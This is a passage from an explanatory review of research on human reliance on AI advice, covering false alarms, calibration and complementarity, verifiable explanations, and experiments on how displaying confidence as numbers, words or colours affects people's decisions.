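| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Formula right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
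| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings are true, or about 15%. The detector is fairly good, but there are 99 times as many right formulas as wrong ones, so even a low error rate on the right ones produces many false alarms. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will precede one, even if the sensors are very good.

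If the detector caught all 100 errors, the share of warnings that are true would rise only to 17%. Reducing false alarms instead, from 5% of correct formulas to 1%, would raise it to 48%.

A warning that is usually false can still be well worth obeying. A formula with a warning has a 15% chance of being wrong, so skipping the test costs nine minutes on average, far more than the two minutes the test takes. For a formula without a warning, the expected loss is about four seconds. Here is the total cost of three policies over the 10,000 formulas, assuming again that the test finds every error:

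| Policy | Minutes spent testing | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never test | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Test everything | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Test only after a warning | 1,170 | 600 | 1,770 |

The analyst does best by testing after every warning, even though there are more than five false alarms for every true one, and by trusting the chatbot without testing when it shows no warning.

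### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and holding back when there is no alarm "reliance". Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than reliance on AI advice in general, so "relying on silence" is clearer here.

Compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, which is 15% in the analyst's case. Reliance on silence should depend only on the share of silences that are correct, which is 99.9%. False alarms should therefore affect only people's willingness to act on alarms, making them less willing, and misses should affect only what people do during silences, making them keep watch.

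People follow only half of this pattern. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A computer-generated voice alerted some students when the gauge left its safe range. One version gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures, and another missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The experimenters told students which kind of mistake to expect.

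As expected, students whose aid missed failures still responded to all its alarms, and only their reliance on its silence seemed to fall. False alarms reduced both response to alarms and reliance on silence. The aid that gave false alarms was always right when silent, so its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alarm. Yet during silences they controlled the ball significantly worse than students with a perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge anyway. They also detected failures less well than students with no aid.

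This was an extreme test, since each faulty aid made only one kind of mistake. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested cues that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids, each preceded by a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". Changing the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on responses to red ones. But when the red cues were only 75% accurate, students gave the green cues no weight, though these were right 90% of the time. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same asymmetry in response times.

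The analyst would lose more time by distrusting the absence of a warning than by ignoring the warnings. Ignoring every warning would bring the total back to 6,000 minutes, the same as having no warnings. If the analyst also distrusted the absence of a warning, and so tested everything, the total would be 20,000 minutes. Such a loss of trust would be a response to the warnings' poor record, unlike habituation, in which people respond less to a warning because they have seen it so often.

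People can also be too slow to stop responding to a bad warning. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to worthless ones until the end.

### When the user is no better on the doubtful cases

The analyst has a test that always finds the error. A doctor looking at an X-ray often has only their own judgement. In that case, low confidence in the tool's reading is useful only if the doctor's reading is better than the tool's.

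Take the X-ray tool that shows 90% on half of 100 images and 50% on the other half, and is right about 45 and 25 of them respectively. Two doctors each accept its readings on the 90% images and replace its readings on the 50% images with their own:

| | Accuracy on the tool's 90% images | Accuracy on the tool's 50% images | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
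| Doctor B | 96% | 48% | 72% | 69% |

Suppose two doctors use a tool whose confidence figures are perfectly calibrated. Each accepts its answer on images where its confidence is high and judges the rest themselves. Doctor A is much less accurate than the tool overall but good at the images where its confidence is low, so together they do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. Doctor B is more accurate than the tool overall but struggles with those same low-confidence images, and the pair does worse than either would alone. A doctor who uses the tool this way can achieve complementarity only by being more accurate than the tool on the low-confidence images.

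Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people earned more than $50,000, then let them switch to an AI's prediction. Workers who saw the AI's confidence switched more often when it was high, as they should, but their final answers were no more accurate. The AI was more accurate than the workers alone at every confidence level, so keeping their own answers when it was unsure did not make them more accurate.

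Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when a person's and a system's errors are too correlated, meaning they tend to fail on the same cases, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Their formula for the limit on correlation is an approximation for decision-makers not much better than chance, so the general point is safer to rely on than the numbers.

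A natural policy is to follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration alone can't make this safe. In yes-or-no decisions, any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always defers to the same one. Here is an invented case with 300 images:

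| | Tool | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images of kind 1 | 90% sure, right on 90 | 70% sure, right on 100 |
| 100 images of kind 2 | 70% sure, right on 100 | 90% sure, right on 90 |
| 100 images of kind 3 | 70% sure, right on 40 | Same answers, 70% sure |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each is right on 90 of the 100 images where they are 90% sure and 140 of the 200 where they are 70% sure, for a total of 230. But following whoever is more confident gets only 90 + 90 + 40 = 220 right. On images of kind 1, the doctor's 70% confidence is far too low, and nobody can see this from the confidence figures alone.

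Peng and colleagues identify one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain. One party could therefore decide everything while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Otherwise, someone has to compare both parties' answers with the truth to find out which kinds of case each handles better. A warning about a known weak spot provides part of that information, but the doctor also needs to know how well doctors do on such cases.

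These limits apply when people can only choose between existing answers. A doctor who orders another scan has new evidence and may get a case right that both the doctor and the tool would have got wrong without it.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

More evidence is often expensive. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it makes the answer cheaper to check. Their paper, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), sets out to explain why so many experiments had found no benefit from explanations. The argument runs roughly as follows:

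1. To beat both the system and the person working alone, the person must accept enough of the system's right answers and reject enough of its wrong ones. This requires some way of telling them apart case by case.
2. An explanation can provide this by letting the person confirm the answer with less work than solving the problem from scratch. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall.
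3. Most explanations don't do this. They describe how the system reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the words that most influenced it.
4. In many tasks, no explanation could do it. Nobody can confirm today that a defendant will commit another crime next year.

They conclude that explanations will rarely produce complementarity. The decision rule makes their second premise more precise. If the analyst could check a formula only by rebuilding it in 20 minutes, checking would be worthwhile when confidence was below 67%. An explanation that cut the check to 30 seconds would raise that threshold to about 99%. Experimenters can test this premise by varying how hard an explanation is to check.

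For the third premise, Fok and Weld describe two ways an AI's explanation of its reasoning can mislead users. The AI may give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. For example, it may call a film review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects, when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. It may also give bad reasons for a right answer, and a user who notices them may reject the answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch and so saves no time.

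Fok and Weld list 29 published results as evidence. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI together beat either working alone, which is called complementarity. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and 21 of those showed no complementarity. The remaining three did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, after they had been published. The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the explanation. A maze, for example, has a definite answer that anyone can recognise, which may itself help people work with an AI.

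One objection is that an explanation can expose a mistake without proving any answer right. If a tool diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but think such obvious failures are rare. They also accept that verification is a matter of degree and can work in only one direction. If an AI highlights a path through a maze and the path crosses a wall, the AI's reasoning has failed, but the maze may still have another way out.

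The argument fits a pattern in chatbot research. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies in which people used AI answers that could be false. Source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

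### Following the system too often, or in the wrong cases

Appropriate reliance is usually defined by whether the AI turns out to be right. Fok and Weld illustrate the weakness of this definition with loans. Suppose a bank receives two identical applications and an AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the AI's advice once and rejected it once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld would instead judge the officer by whether they followed the more likely to be right of the AI and their own judgment, given what they could know at the time.

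*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to cases where the person and the AI disagree. It compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right.

Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree on 100 X-rays, and one of them is right each time. The tool is right on 90% of the 50 clear images and 30% of the 50 blurred ones. The doctor follows the tool on 70 of the 100 images and ends up with 58 right answers.

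| Policy on the 100 disagreements | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep the doctor's reading | 40 |
| Always follow the tool | 60 |
| Follow the tool on clear images only (ideal) | 80 |
| Follow the tool 70 times, choosing the best 70 | 72 |
| What the doctor achieved, following the tool 70 times | 58 |

The doctor gets 22 fewer answers right than the ideal. Eight of these are reliance loss, because following the tool 70 times instead of 50 would lose eight answers even with the best possible choice of images. The other 14 are discrimination loss, because the doctor followed the tool on the wrong images. The paper divides both losses by the ideal's advantage over the better of the doctor and the tool working alone, which is 20 answers here. A doctor who followed the tool on 50 images picked at random would have no reliance loss but would get only 50 answers right.

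The two losses need different remedies. Telling the doctor to trust the tool less could recover the eight answers, but recovering the 14 requires information that varies between images, such as a confidence figure or a warning about blur.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from a law school entrance test, with or without explanations. The explanations hadn't helped, and the experimenters suspected overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often but lost little by doing so. Most of their total loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

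That result depends on how well the ideal decision-maker is assumed to perform. The main analysis estimated this performance from the experiment's own answers, which almost lets the ideal decision-maker know the outcome of each question in advance and so exaggerates how much people could have achieved. Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

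In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgements to the AI's. The experiment was therefore very unlikely to show complementarity, whatever explanations were tested.

### What an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, extend this approach to explanations. They first prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from a typical explanation. Software computes the explanation from the case and the system's answer, so someone who has both and can draw every conclusion from them learns nothing from it. If explanations help people, it is because people overlook or misuse information they already have.

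The paper therefore proposes measuring three quantities:

- **Theoretic value:** how much better an ideal reasoner would decide with the details of each case than with only the overall odds. If this is small, no explanation can help much.
- **Human-complementary value:** how much of that improvement remains after counting the information people already use in their own decisions.
- **Behavioural value:** how much better people actually decide when experimenters show them the explanation.

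Researchers can estimate the first two before testing any explanation on people if they have cases with known outcomes and, for the second, a sample of unaided decisions. They also have to score how good or bad each outcome would be. In the paper's biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it finds nothing, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. Guo, Ustun and Hullman used hospital records to estimate that the details of each case could raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a reasoner who knew only the overall odds would get.

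They then reanalysed two older experiments. When people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using, so the method would have predicted this failure, although the researchers already knew the result when they applied it. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and had much more to gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points.

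Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the answer. They argue that information can also help people make better use of what they know, for instance by showing that the system is unreliable. But their example, a summary of the system's accuracy, indicates how far to trust the system without giving a reason for its answer, so it is weak evidence about explanations that do give reasons.

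The hotel-review experiment doesn't settle the dispute either. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, nearly as much as highlighting the influential ones. Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer, so explanations can improve decisions without verification. But the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided participants 51%, so anything that persuaded people to follow it more often would have improved their results. Fok and Weld's claim is about people and AI together doing better than either alone, but participants in this experiment would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

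## Experiments on showing how confident the system is

To judge whether a confidence figure helps, we first need to know what people do with AI answers that come without one.

### Answers with no confidence attached

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 were often right on all but one of the questions, so the experiments measure how people respond to wrong answers rather than how often current chatbots give them.

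In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The three later experiments also scored the answers. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with AI got 9.2%. The share of right answers couldn't have fallen if people had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right.

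They were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with AI. People who declined to answer presumably lowered the first average, but they account for only 17% of responses. Even if all of them reported zero confidence, the average for the rest would be about 36.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and about 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI declined 41%, got 27% right and lost about half a cent. The payments did reduce how often people asked for advice, from 5.3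 of the six questions to 4.5. Results were similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such poor advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. I think that is too strong, because participants had little reason to suspect that the model would get these questions wrong. Someone who has seen chatbots answer many trivia questions correctly might reasonably expect correct answers here too. A confidence figure is supposed to warn users when an answer may be wrong, but the experiments didn't test one, as IBM Think pointed out in an article on the research.

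Other recent experiments also found that people readily follow bad AI advice. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants in a study by Wharton researchers accepted wrong AI answers about 80% of the time. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

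### How people guess a system's confidence

When a system shows no confidence figure, people form their own impression of how sure it is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched an agent pick which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the agent answered quickly and when it was right. Speed is a reasonable clue to another person's confidence, but a chatbot may be slow only because its servers are busy.

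Each participant watched "another person" and "a robot" make choices. Their choices came from the same statistical model of a real person's performance, yet participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the robot "a computer algorithm" (57 against 48). It was smaller on a quiz about countries' populations (63 against 59) and disappeared overall on a task of recognising emotions in faces.

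Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to machines because they expect machines to be better at the task. To test this, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made both algorithms 65% accurate and stopped showing whether each choice was right. People still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident (59 versus 55). The difference is small, but it shows that a system's earlier record can affect how confident its later answers seem.

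In another of the experiments, 52 people made their own choice, saw advice and could then switch. When the advice contradicted them, the odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from "a computer algorithm" as from "another participant", although the two advisers were equally accurate. The experiment didn't measure how confident the advisers seemed, so people may have switched simply because they thought algorithms were more accurate.

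In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated an AI's definite answers as no more confident when it sometimes refused to answer than when it never did. They don't seem to have taken the refusals as a clue to its confidence, although a system that sometimes refuses presumably has better grounds for the answers it does give.

### Three possible effects of a confidence figure

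Showing a confidence figure can change how often people follow the system overall. It can also lead them to follow the system more when the figure is high and less when it is low. It can improve their decisions too, but neither of the other effects guarantees this.

Suppose a person and a system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the system is right on 60 of them. It shows high confidence on 50 questions and low confidence on the other 50. If its figures are informative, it might be right on 45 of the first 50 and 15 of the second. If they are uninformative, it is right on 30 of each. Here is how many questions the person ends up getting right:

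| How often the person follows the system | Informative figures | Uninformative figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time, whatever the figure | 50 | 50 |
| 80% of the time, whatever the figure (shifted) | 56 | 56 |
| 80% when confidence is high, 20% when it is low (more selective) | 68 | 50 |

The shift gains six correct answers in both columns because the system is right more often than the person when they disagree. If the system were worse than the person, the same shift would lose correct answers. Selective reliance gains 18 correct answers if the figures are informative and none if they aren't.

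### More selective, but no more accurate

In an early experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 72 online workers guessed people's incomes with help from a model. Seeing the model's confidence made workers rely on it more selectively but did not improve their decisions. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 people, eight from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. Half of the workers saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Workers earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one, and they learned the correct answer after every case.

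Without the message, workers switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With it, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Between those levels, the message made little difference. Workers therefore relied on the AI more selectively, and also more often overall. The same happened among workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

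None of this made a significant difference to accuracy. Workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%. When the AI was very confident, the workers had usually reached the same answer already, so they had few answers to change. When the AI was unsure, it was still more accurate than the workers.

With only 36 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Zhang and colleagues had also hoped that workers would do better if they had information the AI lacked. They told half the workers that their AI had no access to marital status, the most useful item in each profile. This had no detectable effect on how often workers switched, which makes sense because leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

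In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle used a similar task and got a more encouraging result. They recruited 112 online workers and chose cases on which the model was right 75% of the time, about as often as the workers. One group saw only the model's answer, and a second also saw its confidence in that answer. A third group saw both, plus how often the model was right for each type of answer, which was 91% when it predicted a salary below $100,000 and 59% when it predicted a higher one. The fourth group saw all of this and explanations.

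People who saw the model's answer and confidence became more accurate than both the model and their own first guesses, a result called synergy. People who saw only the answer improved on their first guesses but didn't significantly beat the model. The other two groups beat the model but didn't significantly improve on their first guesses, perhaps because they started out more accurate and had less room to improve.

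This is weaker evidence that showing confidence helps than it may seem. Papantonis and Belle compared each group's final accuracy with the model's and with that of the group's own first guesses, but not with the other groups'. With about 28 people in each group, one group could easily reach statistical significance while another narrowly missed it, even if the display made no difference.

Most of the improvement in the experiment came on cases where participants were unsure and the model was sure. When participants were sure and the model wasn't, they mostly kept their answers and their accuracy hardly changed. Participants' ratings of how much they relied on the model also varied more with their own confidence than with the model's. The ratings were 7.8% lower when participants felt sure of their own answer, but only 2.4% higher when the model was confident.

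Only the group that saw the answer and its confidence reported relying more on confident predictions, by 9.8%. In the two groups that also saw the model's record for each type of answer, reported reliance hardly varied with confidence. These participants may have relied on the record instead, in which case adding a second accurate figure can make people pay less attention to the first. But participants rated their own reliance, and people may be poor judges of what influenced them.

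### When reliance and accuracy move in opposite directions

The systems in those two experiments were at least about as accurate as their users. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) also tested a much less accurate one. In this experiment, 135 online workers sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". Each worker got advice from one of three image classifiers. One was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Some workers saw only the classifier's top choice highlighted. Others saw all the plausible categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Workers saw the correct answer after every photograph.

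This is how the confidence display changed the odds of switching to a different answer, and the odds of ending up with the right one:

| Classifier's accuracy | Odds of switching | Odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below people's | Up 56% | Down 23% |
| About the same as people's | Up 41% | No significant change |
| Above people's | Down 30% | Up 14% |

People given the worst classifier switched more and did worse than people given the best one. An experimenter who measured only switching could easily conclude that the display worked best with the worst classifier.

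Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that workers using the best classifier could see when it was unsure and keep their own answers, especially when they felt confident. The worst classifier also had the least accurate confidence figures, so its display may have misled workers. Accuracy and calibration varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which might have influenced workers regardless of the shading.

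The effects may be less certain than the published ranges suggest. The analysis adjusted for how distorted the photographs were, but apparently not for each worker having supplied 192 answers. Each group had only 20 to 24 workers, so a few unusually good or careless ones could have noticeably affected the results.

### Confidence figures that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's accuracy the same and changed only its confidence figures. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% right, and the simulated AI got 70% right. Its average confidence was 60% for one group of 42, 70% for the second and 80% for the third. Participants judged ten practice photographs and then 30 more, and never learned which answers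 were right.

| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Inflated confidence figures increased overreliance (a "misuse" rate of 41%, against 28% with matching figures), and low ones increased underreliance (a "disuse" rate of 83%, against 73%). In both cases, people benefited less from the advice.

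Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. They could hardly have done better without knowing which answers were right, and neither could anyone who uses a chatbot for questions they can't check.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested more extreme errors. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt at each puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Half the suggestions were right. On eight puzzles, the label was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. On seven this was reversed, and on the other five the label was medium.

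Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with helpful labels and by only 2 points on the seven with misleading ones. When people started out wrong and the AI was right, they usually accepted its suggestion if it came with high confidence and usually rejected it if confidence was low. They also accepted wrong suggestions more often when confidence was high.

Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the sets really differ in discrimination. High confidence always meant that the AI was right in the first set and wrong in the second. Few real systems are that good or that bad, so the 18-point gap is probably much larger than the gain from recalibrating an ordinary tool. All the participants also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of the gap.

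Across the two sets, eight of the 15 high- or low-confidence labels were helpful and seven were misleading, so overall they were barely better than chance. People still used them to decide which suggestions to rely on. They also rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings differed much less between helpful and misleading labels (2.21 against 2.09).

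Making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy in a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues. This could happen when the system is more accurate than its users but they follow it too rarely, as in the example of the 100 disagreements, where following it more often added six correct answers. If the system were less accurate than its users, the same inflation would lower their accuracy, and they couldn't tell this from the confidence figures.

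### Warning people that the figures are wrong

If a system's confidence figures are too high, its maker could tell users so. Li and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with another 126 people. Before the practice photographs, they told each person whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained what that meant. They also showed people, during practice, which answers were right, and told them how accurate the AI had been overall.

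Most people understood the message. The share who recognised the overconfident AI rose from 26% to 74%, and the share who recognised the underconfident one from 29% to 76%. Yet their decisions were no better than in the first experiment.

With the overconfident AI, the warning lowered the misuse rate from 41% to 32% but raised the disuse rate from 73% to 80%. The gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. Someone who corrected the AI's confidence figures perfectly would have subtracted about ten points from each and then behaved like the people with the well-calibrated AI, whose adoption rate was 59% in this experiment. Instead, the adoption rate fell from 70% to 46%, so the warning had replaced overreliance with underreliance.

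People who were warned that the AI was underconfident should have followed it more, because it was better than its confidence figures implied. Their adoption rate rose only from 40% to 45%, which wasn't a significant change, and they reported less trust in its predictions than people who had received no warning. They seem to have taken the bad confidence figures as a sign that the answers were bad too, although the AI was right 70% of the time throughout.

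The wording of the warning may have contributed. It explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one and could have led people to overcorrect. The wording can't explain the result for the underconfident AI, because that message exaggerated how much more accurate the AI was than its stated confidence. People also received the warning together with feedback on the practice answers, so we can't tell which of the two lowered their trust.

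Even after a clear warning, users must work out how far to adjust each confidence figure. Software can correct the figures before users see them, for example through temperature scaling. In both of Li and colleagues' experiments, the participants shown figures that needed no correction gained the most from the AI's advice.

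## Experiments on numbers, words and highlighting

Even a well-calibrated system has to present its uncertainty in some form. A chatbot with a 70% chance of being right could show "70%", write "I'm fairly sure", shade the doubtful words in red or list two possible answers.

Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a new display lowers these figures to 60% and 40%. The display reduces overreliance by a third, but people now reject twice as many right answers and are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A display that lowered the figures to 78% and 40% would be far more useful, because it would help people single out the wrong answers.

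### What people think "85% confident" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151.

The eight interviewees were Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot discussing a drug's side effects, with "85%" under one reply and "30%" under another. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took 85% as the chance that the reply was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

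These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks that 85% of the reply is accurate may look for errors in an answer that is entirely right, while someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer has little reason to check it again. Most interviewees still preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because they seemed more exact, though some called the percentages vague because nothing explained where they came from. The interviews covered only eight young people, too few to show how common each reading is.

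The survey covered American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment and games. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online or read the chatbot's sources. About 95% said they checked answers sometimes but not always, though people may overstate how often they check.

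Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, simple physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Warren and colleagues varied whether the answer was right and what appeared with it: nothing, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or high or low confidence in one of three designs. They assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment measures how people react to a confidence indicator but can't test whether an accurate one helps them spot wrong answers.

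People reacted only weakly to the stated confidence, rating high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62 on a five-point scale of accuracy. Taken literally, "30%" means the answer is probably wrong, but the average rating for low-confidence answers was still on the accurate side of the scale. People trusted high and low labels slightly more than percentages, and the same was true of source icons. None of the designs significantly raised or lowered trust compared with showing nothing.

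The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. The differences between indicators disappeared, and participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones. The indicators may still have been useful beforehand, since nobody needs a confidence figure for an answer they already know to be right or wrong. However, trust fell more after a high-confidence answer (0.57 points on average) than after a low-confidence one (0.41).

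### Percentages, frequencies and colours

Explaining what a percentage counts can make it clearer. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, asked 86 people to imagine a retirement village with an AI that predicted residents' risk of heart disease. One group saw only a percentage, such as "90% confident". Another also saw a frequency, such as the AI having been right for 180 of 200 similar residents.

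The two formats had about the same effect on whether people would accept a prediction. In both groups, 90% confidence made people more willing to accept it, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and 65% confidence made them less willing, by about a quarter of a point. A third group of 29 people saw both formats. When asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the frequency in 90 of 116 responses and the percentage alone in 10. People's preferences therefore don't reliably show which format will change their decisions.

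A frequency can also show how much evidence a percentage is based on. Records of 18 out of 20 and 180 out of 200 are both 90%, but the second is much stronger evidence that the AI is reliable. Among people who saw only the frequency format, records based on 200 residents made them more willing to accept a prediction, and records based on 20 made them less willing. This effect didn't appear in the group that saw both formats. Zukerman and Maruf didn't measure whether either format helped people reject wrong predictions.

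Some patients don't understand a risk prediction even when it is also explained as a frequency. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes a public calculator for fertility patients. It might give a 35.04% chance of a first baby after one cycle of treatment and explain that this means about 35 out of 100 couples. Among 37 patients who left feedback, 24% said they didn't understand what their results meant. The most common question, which rewording the percentage can't answer, was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a medical detail that the calculator hadn't asked about.

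Colours are simpler than numbers but convey less information. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI ranked eight replies. Half the people saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the others saw a traffic light.

Neither format won overall, and the two emails that Markus and colleagues discuss in detail gave opposite results:

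| Top two replies, as decimals | As traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light wrongly put people off the second reply to the first email. For the other email, two yellow lights made the replies look equally good, which may have led people to read both, while the decimals made one look clearly better. If so, the result depended on where the designer happened to put the boundary between colours. This explanation is tentative because the emails also differed in difficulty, and the paper is inconsistent about which ones had a wrong reply in first place.

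### Hedges in words

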